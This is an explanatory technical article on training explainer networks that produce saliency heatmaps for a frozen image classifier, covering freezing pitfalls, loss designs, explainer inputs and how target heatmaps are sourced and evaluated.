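# Training an explainer to produce heatmaps for a frozen classifier

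## The parts of a frozen-classifier experiment

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. A frozen-classifier experiment investigates which parts of the picture those scores depended on. The experimenter keeps a trained classifier fixed and trains a second network, the explainer, to produce a heatmap for any picture. A heatmap is a grid of numbers, each representing how much one pixel or region mattered to the classifier's output.

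A heatmap is useful even when the classifier is highly accurate. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could identify every polar bear correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear. A faithful heatmap, meaning one that marks what the classifier used, would then highlight the snow. An outline of the bear would be wrong, even if it looked sensible to a person.

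### Scores, probabilities and masks

The raw class scores, or logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. In a three-class example from the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

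A heatmap explains the classifier's score for one class. Different pixels may raise the scores for "chicken" and "dog", so the experimenter has to choose which class to explain. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) explains the class with the highest probability and, when the classifier is wrong, also the true class.

A heatmap whose values run from 0 to 1 can also serve as a mask. Multiplying the picture by the mask gives the masked-in image, which keeps the marked parts, and multiplying it by one minus the mask gives the masked-out image, which lacks them. A pixel of brightness 0.8 under a mask value of 0.25 has brightness 0.2 in the masked-in image and 0.6 in the masked-out image.

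### One picture at a time, or a trained explainer

Most methods of making a heatmap start from scratch with every picture. The gradient method needs the least computation, because a single backward pass through the classifier gives, for each pixel, how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Occlusion measures changes in the score more directly, by sliding a blank patch across the picture and recording how far the score falls at each position. Even with a 16-pixel patch moved in 16-pixel steps, a 224-by-224-pixel picture requires 196 runs of the classifier. A third method searches for the best mask for a single picture by gradient descent, which normally takes more than 100 iterations according to Dabkowski and Gal.

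An amortised explanation takes one forward pass of a trained explainer. The heavy computation happens during training, which is done once. On the same vision transformer classifier, Schinagl and colleagues' explainer took 0.016 seconds per picture, while a method that optimises each heatmap separately took 13.6 seconds. Other per-picture methods are similarly slow. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient XAI Techniques* that SHAP, which averages over many combinations of present and absent features, takes about 27 seconds for a single image of 32 by 32 pixels.

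Schinagl and colleagues trained the explainer for about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. They calculate that it saves time overall after about 1,200 heatmaps compared with the 13.6-second method, and after 14,000 to 19,000 compared with two faster perturbation methods. These figures are based on elapsed time. In processor time they would be roughly four times as high, because training used four processors and explaining uses one. The explainer saves no time over gradient methods. Grad-CAM, a common one, needed 0.014 seconds per heatmap in the same comparison, so the case for a trained explainer over gradients has to rest on the quality of its heatmaps.

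The evidence is mixed on whether a trained explainer produces better or worse explanations than a method that works on each case separately. Chuang and colleagues warn that an explainer that has learned what explanations are generally like may do worse on a single case. On a table of census data with 13 features, they found the amortised method more than 6,000 times faster than SHAP, with an error about three times as large. Dabkowski and Gal argue the reverse for images, because a mask optimised for one picture overfits to it, while a network that has to work for all pictures can't do this as easily. They measured localisation error, the share of images where the box drawn around the heatmap overlaps too little with the box people drew around the object. Their explainer's error was 36.9%, against 43.1% for per-picture optimisation. That is a real difference in how well the heatmaps agree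 with people, but an outline of the bear would score well on this measure even for the classifier that looks only for snow.

The design dates from that 2017 paper, whose masking model could process more than a hundred pictures a second, and it is still in use. Schinagl and colleagues applied it to current vision transformers in 2026. *GRAIL* (2026) compresses a slow attribution method for time series into a network that needs one pass, and *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does something similar for a model that reasons in words about images.

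### One training step

The experiment in *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) is easy to follow. The researchers fine-tuned two standard classifiers on ordinary, unmasked photographs and froze them. Each step of training the explainer then ran as follows.

1. The explainer receives a picture and puts out one mask for every class.
2. The program merges the masks of the classes that are really in the picture, taking the largest value at each pixel.
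3. It multiplies the picture by the merged mask, and separately by one minus that mask.
4. The frozen classifier scores both results.
5. The loss, a single number that training tries to lower, is small when the classifier names the right classes from the masked-in image and is as undecided as possible about the masked-out one. Further terms penalise masks that are large or ragged.
6. The program works out how the loss would change with each weight of the explainer, and adjusts those weights a little.

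The last step is where the frozen network does its work. Write θ for the explainer's weights, m for the mask, x′ for the masked image, p for the classifier's output and L for the part of the loss that depends on p. The chain rule then gives, for either masked image,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂p · ∂p/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂m · ∂m/∂θ.

The classifier enters the calculation through the second factor, the derivative of its output with respect to its input. The calculation includes no derivative with respect to the classifier's weights, so it can run through the classifier without producing an update to them.

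Scoring masked images in this way is one of two kinds of training signal. In the other, the experimenter supplies a target heatmap as the correct answer, and the loss measures how far the explainer's output is from it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) has an example from text classification, in which a slow estimator first computes an importance score for every word and a second network then learns to reproduce the scores. The classifier is needed only for the first step, so it doesn't have to run while the explainer trains. Some designs fall in between, with targets that are measured on the model but no target heatmap. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* removes random sets of regions, measures how each removal changes the model's confidence, and trains the explainer so that the sum of its region scores over each set tracks the measured effect.

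The two families have different weaknesses. An explainer that copies targets can be no more faithful than those targets, and Schinagl and colleagues note that it may inherit the biases of the method that produced them. An explainer trained with masked images learns directly from the classifier's responses, but those images differ from the whole photographs the classifier was trained on.

Two loss functions recur in both. Cross entropy, for a single correct class, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to that class. If the picture above is a chicken, the probability of 0.69 gives a loss of 0.37, and if it is a dog, the probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between output and target, so a heatmap value of 0.7 where the target has 1.0 adds 0.09 to the sum being averaged.

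### What freezing involves

Freezing a network means keeping its weights fixed while another network trains. In code this requires changing more than one setting, and it is easy to miss one.

The obvious way to freeze a classifier is to stop training from updating its weights. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras programming library, describes an attribute that removes a layer's weights from the list that training updates. PyTorch, another widely used library, has an equivalent flag on each parameter, described in its manual page *Autograd mechanics*.

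Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales its inputs using a mean and a variance. During training, it computes both from the current batch of pictures and keeps a running average of them. In ordinary use, it applies the stored averages. These averages change whenever pictures pass through the layer in training mode, not through gradient descent, so switching off weight updates does not necessarily keep them constant. In Keras, freezing a batch-normalisation layer also puts it into inference mode, which fixes the averages. In PyTorch, the experimenter has to set evaluation mode separately. If the experimenter forgets, the weights stay constant but the stored averages drift towards those of masked images, and by the end of the run the classifier is no longer the network that the heatmaps were supposed to explain.

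Evaluation mode also turns off dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's units to zero during training. With dropout on, the same masked image would get a different score each time, which would add noise to the explainer's training signal.

Evaluation mode leaves gradients on, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Does gradients change in Model.eval()?* points out, and the masked-image loss needs them. PyTorch records an operation for the backward pass if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. The frozen weights no longer do, but the masked image does because it came out of the explainer, so gradients can still flow through the classifier to the explainer. No-grad mode, a separate setting, turns this recording off. That is harmless when the classifier only has to produce scores, for instance for occlusion targets computed in advance. But if it were applied to the classifier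 in step 4, the classifier's output would no longer help train the explainer. Only the penalties on the mask would, and the mask would shrink to nothing.

The Keras guide includes a simple check that a layer stayed frozen, which copies the layer's weights before training and confirms afterwards that they are identical. Making the same comparison for the whole classifier, including its stored means and variances, detects changes to either the weights or those statistics.

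### Why the classifier stays fixed

Whether a heatmap is correct depends on which classifier it explains. *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) illustrates this with an extreme case, a dataset in which every picture consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left half and another only the right, with the same accuracy, but their faithful heatmaps would not overlap. If the classifier kept changing while the explainer trained, the correct heatmaps would change too.

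In *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019) froze the pre-trained network to ensure that the mask accurately reflects which inputs the network needs. Freezing can't ensure this, because it fixes which network is being studied but doesn't stop the explainer from adding information of its own. In one test, a frozen network that predicts how well chemicals dissolve had a typical error of 0.846 on the original inputs and 0.831 on the masked ones. The gap is small and may be chance, since the dataset has only 1,128 molecules, but a mask that only showed which inputs the network already used would not be expected to improve its predictions.

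Fixing the classifier also makes comparisons possible. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained explainers with different losses against the same network. In one comparison, they changed only the loss term for the masked-out image, from making the classifier undecided to making the true class improbable, and kept the term for the masked-in image. Localisation error rose from 35.7% to 38.0%. Since the classifier was the same in both runs, the change in loss is the likely cause. In joint training, where both networks learn together, the loss can also fall because the classifier has adapted to the masks, so a lower loss is no longer evidence of a better heatmap.

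Phang and colleagues also trained explainers against a pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. With the better of the two losses, this reduced the error from 35.7% with a frozen classifier to 33.4%. They note that such an explainer looks for every region that some classifier could use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a particular one. Someone who wants to find objects, or all the signs of a disease in a scan, may well prefer it. But the frozen classifier is the right reference for finding out what that network relied on, even where its heatmaps look worse.

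The other drawback is that each classifier needs its own explainer. Dabkowski and Gal trained explainers for three classifiers. The one for AlexNet, the weakest classifier, marked slightly larger regions, possibly because a weaker network needs more evidence. Schinagl and colleagues tested an explainer on a classifier that had changed since the explainer was trained. They fine-tuned the classifier on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognised all the sunglasses pictures that had the circle. The explainer trained for the original classifier kept marking the usual features of the class. The heatmap moved to the circle only after they adjusted the explainer for a few steps on the picture being explained, using gradients from the altered classifier.

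## What the explainer is given to work from

In the white-circle test, the explainer kept marking the usual features of sunglasses because it received nothing from the altered classifier. Schinagl and colleagues gave it the picture and the class to explain. Its only other information about the classifier was in its own weights, which had been trained against the original version.

Every trained explainer learns about the classifier through the loss. Some designs also give the explainer a class label, the classifier's output, or the activations of the classifier's hidden layers with each new picture. These inputs can make the classifier's behaviour easier to learn, but they can also make it easier to produce a convincing heatmap without learning much about the classifier. An encoder pretrained on something else carries the same risk.

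### The picture alone

Stalder and colleagues give their explainer only the picture. The explainer is a DeepLabV3, an architecture built for segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to an object. It produces a mask for every class, twenty for the VOC-2007 photographs, so nobody has to specify which class to explain.

To test whether the masks differed, Stalder and colleagues masked pictures of cats and had the frozen classifier score them. The average probability of "cat" was 73% for the unmasked pictures, 61% with the explainer's cat mask and 6% with its dog mask. When they trained the same architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the average was 73% with the cat mask and 59% with the dog mask. Producing a separate mask for each class therefore doesn't ensure that each mask is specific to its class. Stalder and colleagues' own loss penalises marking anything for classes that are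 absent from the picture, which is probably why their masks differed more.

An explainer that works from pixels must recognise cats and dogs itself to predict how the classifier will respond. If the classifier misses a cat in an unusual pose, the explainer may mark the cat anyway. Training encourages this, because human labels, not the classifier's predictions, determine which masks should be filled. Stalder and colleagues chose the labels partly to get heatmaps for classes that the classifier overlooks. They concede that predictions might suit a classifier with many false positives, but they assume the classifier is very accurate on its training pictures. Under that assumption the choice makes little difference in training, but it matters for pictures the classifier gets wrong, which are often the ones people want explained.

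### Adding a class label

Dabkowski and Gal add a class selector, an input that specifies which class to explain. Their explainer is a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, condenses the picture into coarser and coarser grids of features. Its second half enlarges them again, adding back the finer grids to keep the mask sharp. The encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, already trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Its weights are frozen, like those of the classifier being explained.

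The selector acts on the coarsest grid, which has 7 by 7 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each class s has a learned vector C_s, and the cell at position (i, j) has a feature vector X_ij. The explainer computes

Y_ij = X_ij · σ(X_ijᵀ C_s),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the product of the two vectors is 3, the sigmoid gives 0.95 and the cell passes almost unchanged. If it is −3, the sigmoid gives 0.05 and the cell nearly vanishes.

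At first, Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the true class, and the explainer ignored the selector and marked the main object every time. The label usually named that object, so a network could reach just as low a loss by marking it without using the label.

To fix this, they supplied a false class 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the penalty on mask size, which is lowest when the mask is empty. Given a photograph of a beagle, the explainer was now trained to mark the dog when the selector was set to "beagle" and to mark nothing when it was set to "desk". Since the picture is the same in both cases, the explainer can only tell them apart by using the selector. In the published examples, the trained explainer leaves the mask empty when the selector is set to "Irish setter" and the picture doesn't contain one.

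Using false labels makes the explainer less faithful to the classifier, because the classifier's response doesn't enter the loss for those examples. Suppose the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, and the false label for that picture is "wolf". Training then pushes the explainer to mark nothing, although something in the picture made the classifier answer "wolf". A label drawn at random from 1,000 classes would rarely match such a confusion. Still, all the examples with false labels train the explainer to detect whether a class is present according to people, rather than whether the classifier found evidence for it.

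Where the label comes from after training also matters. Dabkowski and Gal supplied the true class when they measured localisation error, so their explainer was given the name of the object it was supposed to find. Phang and colleagues withhold the label because people often want explanations for pictures whose true class they don't know. Schinagl and colleagues use the classifier's own top class by default. This gives the explainer some information about how this classifier responds to the picture, but at most about 10 bits for a choice among 1,000 classes.

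### Adding the classifier's output

The full list of class probabilities would show the explainer when the classifier is unsure and which classes it confuses. In *Learning to Explain*, Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) define their explainer, LTX, as a function of the picture and the classifier's prediction, but they leave the prediction out of the version they build. They argue that the information reaches the explainer through the gradients anyway, because the loss compares the classifier's output on the masked image with that prediction.

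This is true only while there are gradients. In a single forward pass on a new picture, the explainer can use only what it learned in training. LTX addresses this by fine-tuning the explainer on every new picture, with up to 25 updates against the frozen classifier. Fine-tuning once for each class also produces heatmaps for different classes in the same picture. But fine-tuning loses much of the speed that was the reason for training an explainer.

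Giving the explainer the prediction directly would be faster, but the explainer could then encode that prediction in the shape of the mask.

### Reading the classifier's hidden layers

Phang and colleagues connect the explainer to the classifier, a ResNet-50 whose layers form five successive blocks. The explainer receives the activations of these blocks and uses only two layers of convolutions (small filters that slide across a grid) to turn them into a mask. Because the classifier computes new activations for each picture, any change in the classifier also changes what the explainer receives.

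To find out which blocks matter, the researchers trained new explainers with access to only some of them. These are the results with a fixed classifier:

| Blocks the explainer receives | Localisation error | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 46.4% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 36.9% | 41.2% |
| 5 (last) | 37.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 and 5 | 36.1% | 37.8% |
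| 3 to 5 | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Marking the entire picture, which needs no explainer, gives an error of 50.9%. An explainer with only the first block does little better, and its masks cover most of the picture. The last block gives a far lower error, even though its grid is much coarser (7 by 7 cells, compared with 56 by 56 for the first block).

Phang and colleagues infer that the later layers probably contain most of the relevant information. But the first block contains at least as much, because the classifier computes all the later ones from it. The later blocks process that information further. Two layers of convolutions can't recognise a dog from edges and patches of colour, so this explainer has to rely on the recognition that the classifier has already done. This is an advantage, because an explainer with its own 50-layer encoder could do the recognising without the classifier.

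Żołna and colleagues tried joint training both with the explainer's encoder sharing the classifier's weights and with separate weights, and found sharing beneficial.

Access to the late layers doesn't guarantee a faithful heatmap. A classifier that identifies polar bears by the snow may still have features that respond to fur, and an explainer could use these to outline the bear instead of the snow. The last block is also only one step from the class scores, so an explainer that takes it as input effectively receives the classifier's prediction too.

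### Encoders that bring outside knowledge

Training a good encoder takes a lot of data, so most designs use one that has already been trained. That encoder may represent features that the classifier under study does not.

Dabkowski and Gal used their ResNet-50 encoder to explain three classifiers, with localisation errors of 39.8% for AlexNet, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50. They don't find the similarity of the last two results surprising, since the masks for these classifiers looked very similar. The masks may be alike because the two classifiers rely on the same evidence, but using the same frozen encoder for both explainers could also be enough to make them alike. The comparison can't separate these possibilities, although the different result for AlexNet suggests that the classifier has at least some influence.

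Dabkowski and Gal also trained an explainer from random weights on the 32-by-32-pixel pictures in CIFAR-10, and judged that a person could easily recognise the objects after masking. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on a pre-trained model, which might introduce biases. That seems right for small pictures in ten classes, but it doesn't show that the encoder in the ImageNet experiments introduced no biases. They leave the study of the explainer's own biases to future work.

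Stalder and colleagues avoided the problem by training their DeepLabV3 from scratch. The usual pre-trained version has learned from pictures in which people outlined every object. It could draw a neat outline of a cat before receiving any response from the classifier, and the outline would look like a successful explanation. The version trained from scratch sometimes marked things outside the object. In a picture of a train, it included the tracks, as did the other methods tested, most of which compute each heatmap afresh from the classifier. This agreement is some evidence that the explainer had learned to reflect the classifier's use of the tracks, since a network taught to segment trains would have been trained to leave them out.

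Schinagl and colleagues instead use DINOv3, a large vision model pre-trained on unlabelled pictures, as a frozen encoder. They take features from four of its layers, attach a learned vector for the class to explain, and train only these class vectors and the decoder that combines them with the features into a heatmap. The heatmaps closely follow the contours of objects, and they think this precision is why a single pass can compete with methods that optimise each heatmap separately.

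Some of the heatmaps' sharpness probably comes from DINOv3. In training, Schinagl and colleagues average the heatmap over squares 8 to 32 pixels wide before they test it on the classifier, so the classifier's responses give little indication of where the evidence ends within a square. Randomly varying the squares' size and position provides some finer detail, but an exact outline may still depend more on how DINOv3 represents the object than on which pixels the classifier used.

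LTX's explainer starts as a copy of the classifier without its final classification layers, plus a small network that scores each region. At first, its encoder therefore represents nothing that the classifier doesn't. But the copy's weights change during training, so its features can drift away from the classifier's.

The explainer can also borrow the classifier's final layer. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, Transferable Vision Explainer, which combines a general pre-trained encoder with the classification layer of the network it explains. The classifier's weights then determine what counts as evidence for a class, but they are still applied to features from a different network.

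### What easy learning implies

Phang and colleagues' explainer needs few pictures. They trained it on 10 from each ImageNet class, out of up to 1,250 in the full set, and the localisation error was 38.5%. That was 0.7 percentage points more than with all the pictures and the same number of training steps, and 2.7 points more than after full training. These results are for classifiers that kept learning from masked images, but they report a similar pattern for a fixed one. Training still took as many steps as one pass through the full training set, so each of the 10,000 pictures was used more than a hundred times.

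Barkan and colleagues used even fewer pictures, training LTX on one per class and using another 1,000 to select the best version. Their test results are harder to interpret because they include the effect of fine-tuning on each test picture.

The explainer may learn so easily because the classifier has already located the evidence, and the explainer only has to read it out. A network that Yoshikawa and colleagues built makes this plausible. It applies the same final layer to a summary of the whole picture to get the class scores, and to each patch to get the heatmap. They traced the computation inside it and found that classification and explanation shared most of their steps and diverged only in the last layers. But they had trained this network on both tasks, with target heatmaps, so the finding doesn't show that an ordinary frozen classifier contains a faithful heatmap ready to be read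 out.

The less welcome explanation is that the explainer has learned to find the main object, which takes few examples if the features are good. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer did this before they introduced false labels. Żołna and colleagues report that their explainer works reasonably well even on classes missing from its training, and it can't have learned how classifiers treat those particular classes. But Phang and colleagues got a lower error from 10,000 pictures spread evenly over 1,000 classes than from 12,500 spread evenly over 100. If the skill were completely general, the number of classes shouldn't matter so much.

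Localisation error doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because an explainer scores well on it either way. Phang and colleagues say that their result should lead researchers to rethink the metrics as well as the methods.

A small training set also makes it hard to learn a classifier's peculiarities. Suppose a watermark sways the classifier towards some class but appears in only 1% of that class's pictures. A random sample of ten of those pictures has slightly less than a 10% chance of including the watermark, so an explainer that works from the picture alone would usually have no chance to learn that it matters. An explainer that works from the classifier's late layers might still highlight the watermark if it produces activations like those of the other evidence for the class.

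## Where target heatmaps come from and what they stand for

An explainer that copies target heatmaps can be no more faithful than they are, so their source matters. Targets usually come from the program that drew the pictures, from people, or from a slow attribution method applied to the frozen classifier. The program's heatmaps describe the data, and people's marks describe human judgment. Only the attribution method's output describes the classifier, and it includes that method's errors. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of correct heatmap. One describes the data by marking the features that determine the label. The other describes the classifier by marking the features that influence its prediction, even if it has learned a spurious correlation.

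*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical counterpart to the classifier that detects polar bears by the snow. If every tumour X-ray in a collection also has a small cross at the bottom, a classifier may learn to detect the cross. A doctor would probably reject a heatmap that faithfully highlighted the cross.

### Heatmaps drawn by the image generator

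A program that draws pictures can record where it puts each part, so it can produce a target heatmap for each picture with little extra work. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) uses such a program to draw ten classes of simple images. Three classes show round cells that are plain, crossed by a bar or marked with a plus sign. Three show rectangular cells that differ only in border colour, and three show round cells with one, three or eight tails. The tenth class has no cell.

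The target heatmap gives each pixel one of three values: 0 for the background, 0.4 for the cell, and 0.9 for the features that distinguish its class, such as the tails or the coloured border. Tjoa and Guan chose these features themselves, and they concede that there may be no single unambiguous way to do it. For example, the plain round cell differs from the cell with a bar by lacking the bar. A heatmap can't mark a missing bar, so the program gives 0.9 to the plain cell's border instead.

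Tjoa and Guan fine-tuned three standard networks on these pictures to accuracies between 95% and 99%, then applied eight attribution methods to the networks. They sorted the heatmap values into bands and counted a pixel as a hit only if it was in the same band as the target. The best methods barely reached a precision of 0.4, so only about 40% of the pixels they marked were hits. Most methods left the body of the cell blank, and many marked only edges.

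These scores may be low because the methods failed to show what the networks used, or because the networks didn't use everything in the target. For example, a network might recognise a cell by its tails alone, and a correct heatmap would then leave the body blank and lose points. High accuracy doesn't show which reason applies.

Tjoa and Guan also trained a new network, mabCAM, to classify the cells and reproduce the target heatmaps at the same time. Its precision and recall (the share of the target's pixels that it found) both averaged above 0.8. They expected this, because mabCAM had learned from the targets, while the eight methods had only a classifier to work from. But mabCAM is a different network, so its scores are no evidence that it would explain the original three networks.

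*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) reports a similar gap on synthetic data with known targets, measured by intersection over union (the area shared by the heatmap and target divided by the total area they cover). Two methods computed from a classifier, CAM and Grad-CAM, scored 10.4% and 30.7%, while two image-generating networks scored 87.2% and 91.4%. A network that learns how the classes differ has an advantage in matching a target that shows those differences, regardless of what a particular classifier does.

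### Pixels that help without carrying the label

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) replaces the designer's judgment with a formal rule. A pixel is important only if it is statistically associated with the label, or if the program tied it to the label by construction. The pictures have 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped pieces made of four blocks. There are four tasks with 40,000 pictures for each type of background. In two tasks, the T and the L have fixed positions and only one of them appears. The target marks both positions, because an empty position is as informative as a filled one. In the third task, the program moves and rotates the piece. In the fourth, both pieces appear in every picture, and the class depends on whether they change the background in the same or opposite directions.

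The backgrounds are plain noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the noise next to a piece resembles the noise underneath it. A classifier can use the neighbouring pixels to estimate the noise underneath the piece and subtract it. These neighbouring pixels are called suppressor variables because they improve the prediction despite having no association with the label on their own.

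*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has two inputs. The first is a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = d. The model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If s is 3 and d is 5, the inputs are 8 and 5 and the output is 3. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to 8, so the model depends on x₂ even though x₂ contains no information about the signal.

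Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on classifiers with at least 80% accuracy. In most cases the heatmaps matched the targets less well on smoothed noise than on plain noise, because the methods marked more of the background. Clark and colleagues count these marks as false positives. The marked pixels are unrelated to the label, but a classifier that subtracts the noise does use them, so a heatmap faithful to the classifier would also mark them and score lower.

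One comparison shows especially clearly that the targets describe the data. In the third and fourth tasks, on smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly all the attribution methods. The filter uses only the picture, so it would give the same heatmap for every classifier, including one with random weights. Clark and colleagues take its success as a sign that the attribution methods are poor. It also shows that a heatmap can score well against these targets without containing any information about the classifier.

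Clark and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people often expect a heatmap to show features that are truly related to the outcome. Marks on the background would indeed mislead a doctor who wants to learn the signs of a disease. Gjølbye and colleagues try to show such features without losing the connection to the model. They start from a local approximation of the model's output, because using the true label would explain the task rather than the model, and then use the data to remove suppressors. In the two-input example, this gives x₂ an importance of zero, which is right for someone studying the signal but wrong for someone who wants to know what the model would do if x₂ were faulty.

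### A shape and a coloured corner

A data-based target can mislead by marking pixels the classifier doesn't use. In a small example, each picture is 10 by 10 pixels and has two separate features, a 12-pixel shape and a 4-pixel coloured corner, each of which always indicates the class. The frozen classifier uses only the corner and classifies every picture correctly. The program that draws the pictures supplies a target with the value 1 on the shape and 0 everywhere else.

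A heatmap of the shape matches this target at all 100 pixels, so its mean squared error is 0. An empty heatmap is wrong at the 12 pixels of the shape, which gives an error of 0.12. The faithful heatmap, which marks the corner, misses those 12 pixels and marks 4 that the target leaves blank, which gives 0.16. The faithful heatmap therefore scores worse than an empty one, and training pushes the explainer towards marking the shape.

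Adding the corner to the target doesn't solve the problem, as the errors for three possible targets show:

| Target | Heatmap of the shape | Heatmap of the corner | Empty heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Shape and corner | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Corner only | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |

With both features in the target, the heatmap of the shape still scores higher because the shape has more pixels. Clark and colleagues recognise that a classifier may use only some of the important pixels, and that a heatmap of just those should count as equally correct. One of their measures, importance mass accuracy, allows for this by calculating the share of a heatmap's total value that falls inside the target. But with the second target, the heatmaps of the shape and the corner both get a perfect score of 1, so the measure doesn't separate the wrong explanation from the right one.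 The faithful heatmap scores higher only with the third target, which nobody could choose without knowing what the classifier uses.

A heatmap can therefore match a data-based target perfectly and still be a wrong explanation of the classifier. Testing on new pictures from the same program wouldn't reveal the error, because the shape and the corner always appear together in them.

### Establishing what the classifier uses

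A data-based target is informative when the classifier is known to use the marked features. In the example, the first target would be exactly right if the classifier used the shape, but it is hard to know whether the classifier does.

Researchers commonly infer from a model's accuracy that it uses the intended features. A survey page by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes this as the central assumption behind comparisons with such targets. The corner classifier is a counterexample, since it is always right and never uses the shape. *XAI-Units* (2025) points to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, and concludes that targets derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, whose computation is known because someone designed it. That conclusion is too strict, because there are at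 least three ways to find out what a trained classifier uses.

The first is to remove other cues to the class from the data. Domeniconi and colleagues place six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test pictures have backgrounds that weren't in the training pictures. The background doesn't help tell the classes apart, so a classifier with about 99% accuracy must be using the shapes. Its accuracy still doesn't show which part of the shape matters. A classifier could recognise a triangle by one of its angles, and a target that marks the whole triangle would then mark too much.

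The experimenter can also keep both features but vary them independently. In the corner example, they could draw pictures with the shape of one class and the corner of another. If the classifier always picks the class that matches the corner, the target should mark the corner.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) turns this idea into a benchmark called SMERF, which controls the model's reasoning as well as the data. The motivating example is a model that should recognise baseball bats but may instead infer a bat from a hitter and a glove. In the simplified version, a black 64-by-64-pixel image can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all in random positions. With three options for the letter (A, B or none) and two for each box (present or absent), there are 12 combinations, called buckets.

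They then choose a rule and use it to label the buckets. Under one rule, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. A network trained on all 12 buckets can't use the letter as a shortcut, because the letter varies independently of the boxes. Kim and colleagues test the trained network on new pictures from each bucket separately. Near-perfect accuracy in every bucket shows that its answer depends on the boxes and not on the letter. They derive the target only after this test, marking the two boxes and leaving out the letter.

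In two of SMERF's seven rules, a single object determines the label. Four others are conditional. In one, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. The same picture can therefore have different targets for different networks, which is impossible when the target depends only on the data.

The checks work at the level of whole objects, so they don't show which strokes of a letter the network uses to tell A from B. Missing objects are again a problem. Under the two-box rule, nine of the 12 buckets have the label 0 because at least one box is missing, and the target marks nothing in those pictures. Despite these limits, the targets describe how a trained network actually behaves, unlike the targets for the cells and the T and L pieces.

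The third way is to remove parts of the picture and measure the effect on the classifier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts such as beaks and wings. For a picture x and a part S_j, the importance of the part is

g_j = f(x) − f(x without S_j),

where f is the classifier's output. If the output for a class is 0.9 with the wings and 0.3 without them, the wings have an importance of 0.6. In a photograph, removing a wing would leave a hole or require someone to invent what was behind it, and the classifier might react to that. A drawing program can simply leave the wing out. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the procedure to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

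Removing one part at a time fails when two parts can replace each other. If either the shape or the corner is enough for the classifier's prediction, removing only one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. Removing both would reveal that the classifier depends on them. SMERF's buckets cover such cases because they include every combination.

### Marks made by people

Photographs and medical scans don't come with a program's record of what it drew, so researchers often use outlines, boxes or data on where people looked as targets. DFKI calls agreement with these targets plausibility and distinguishes it from fidelity to the model. The two can differ because people may mark features that the classifier ignores or overlook valid evidence that it uses.

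In *Improving Disease Classification Performance and Explainability of Deep Learning Models in Radiology*, Watanabe, Ketabi and colleagues (2022) examined a network that classifies chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or heart failure and has a decoder trained to reproduce a radiologist's gaze. The decoder's heatmaps looked similar to the gaze, but Grad-CAM heatmaps from the same network did not overlap well with it. They inferred that the classification did not necessarily rely on the areas where the radiologist had looked. This is a visual comparison of a few examples, and Grad-CAM can be wrong too. Still, the decoder's agreement with the gaze isn't evidence about the classification, since the decoder was trained to produce that agreement. With a frozen classifier, the heatmaps would be even less connected to the classification, because gaze targets are the same whichever classifier is under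 study.

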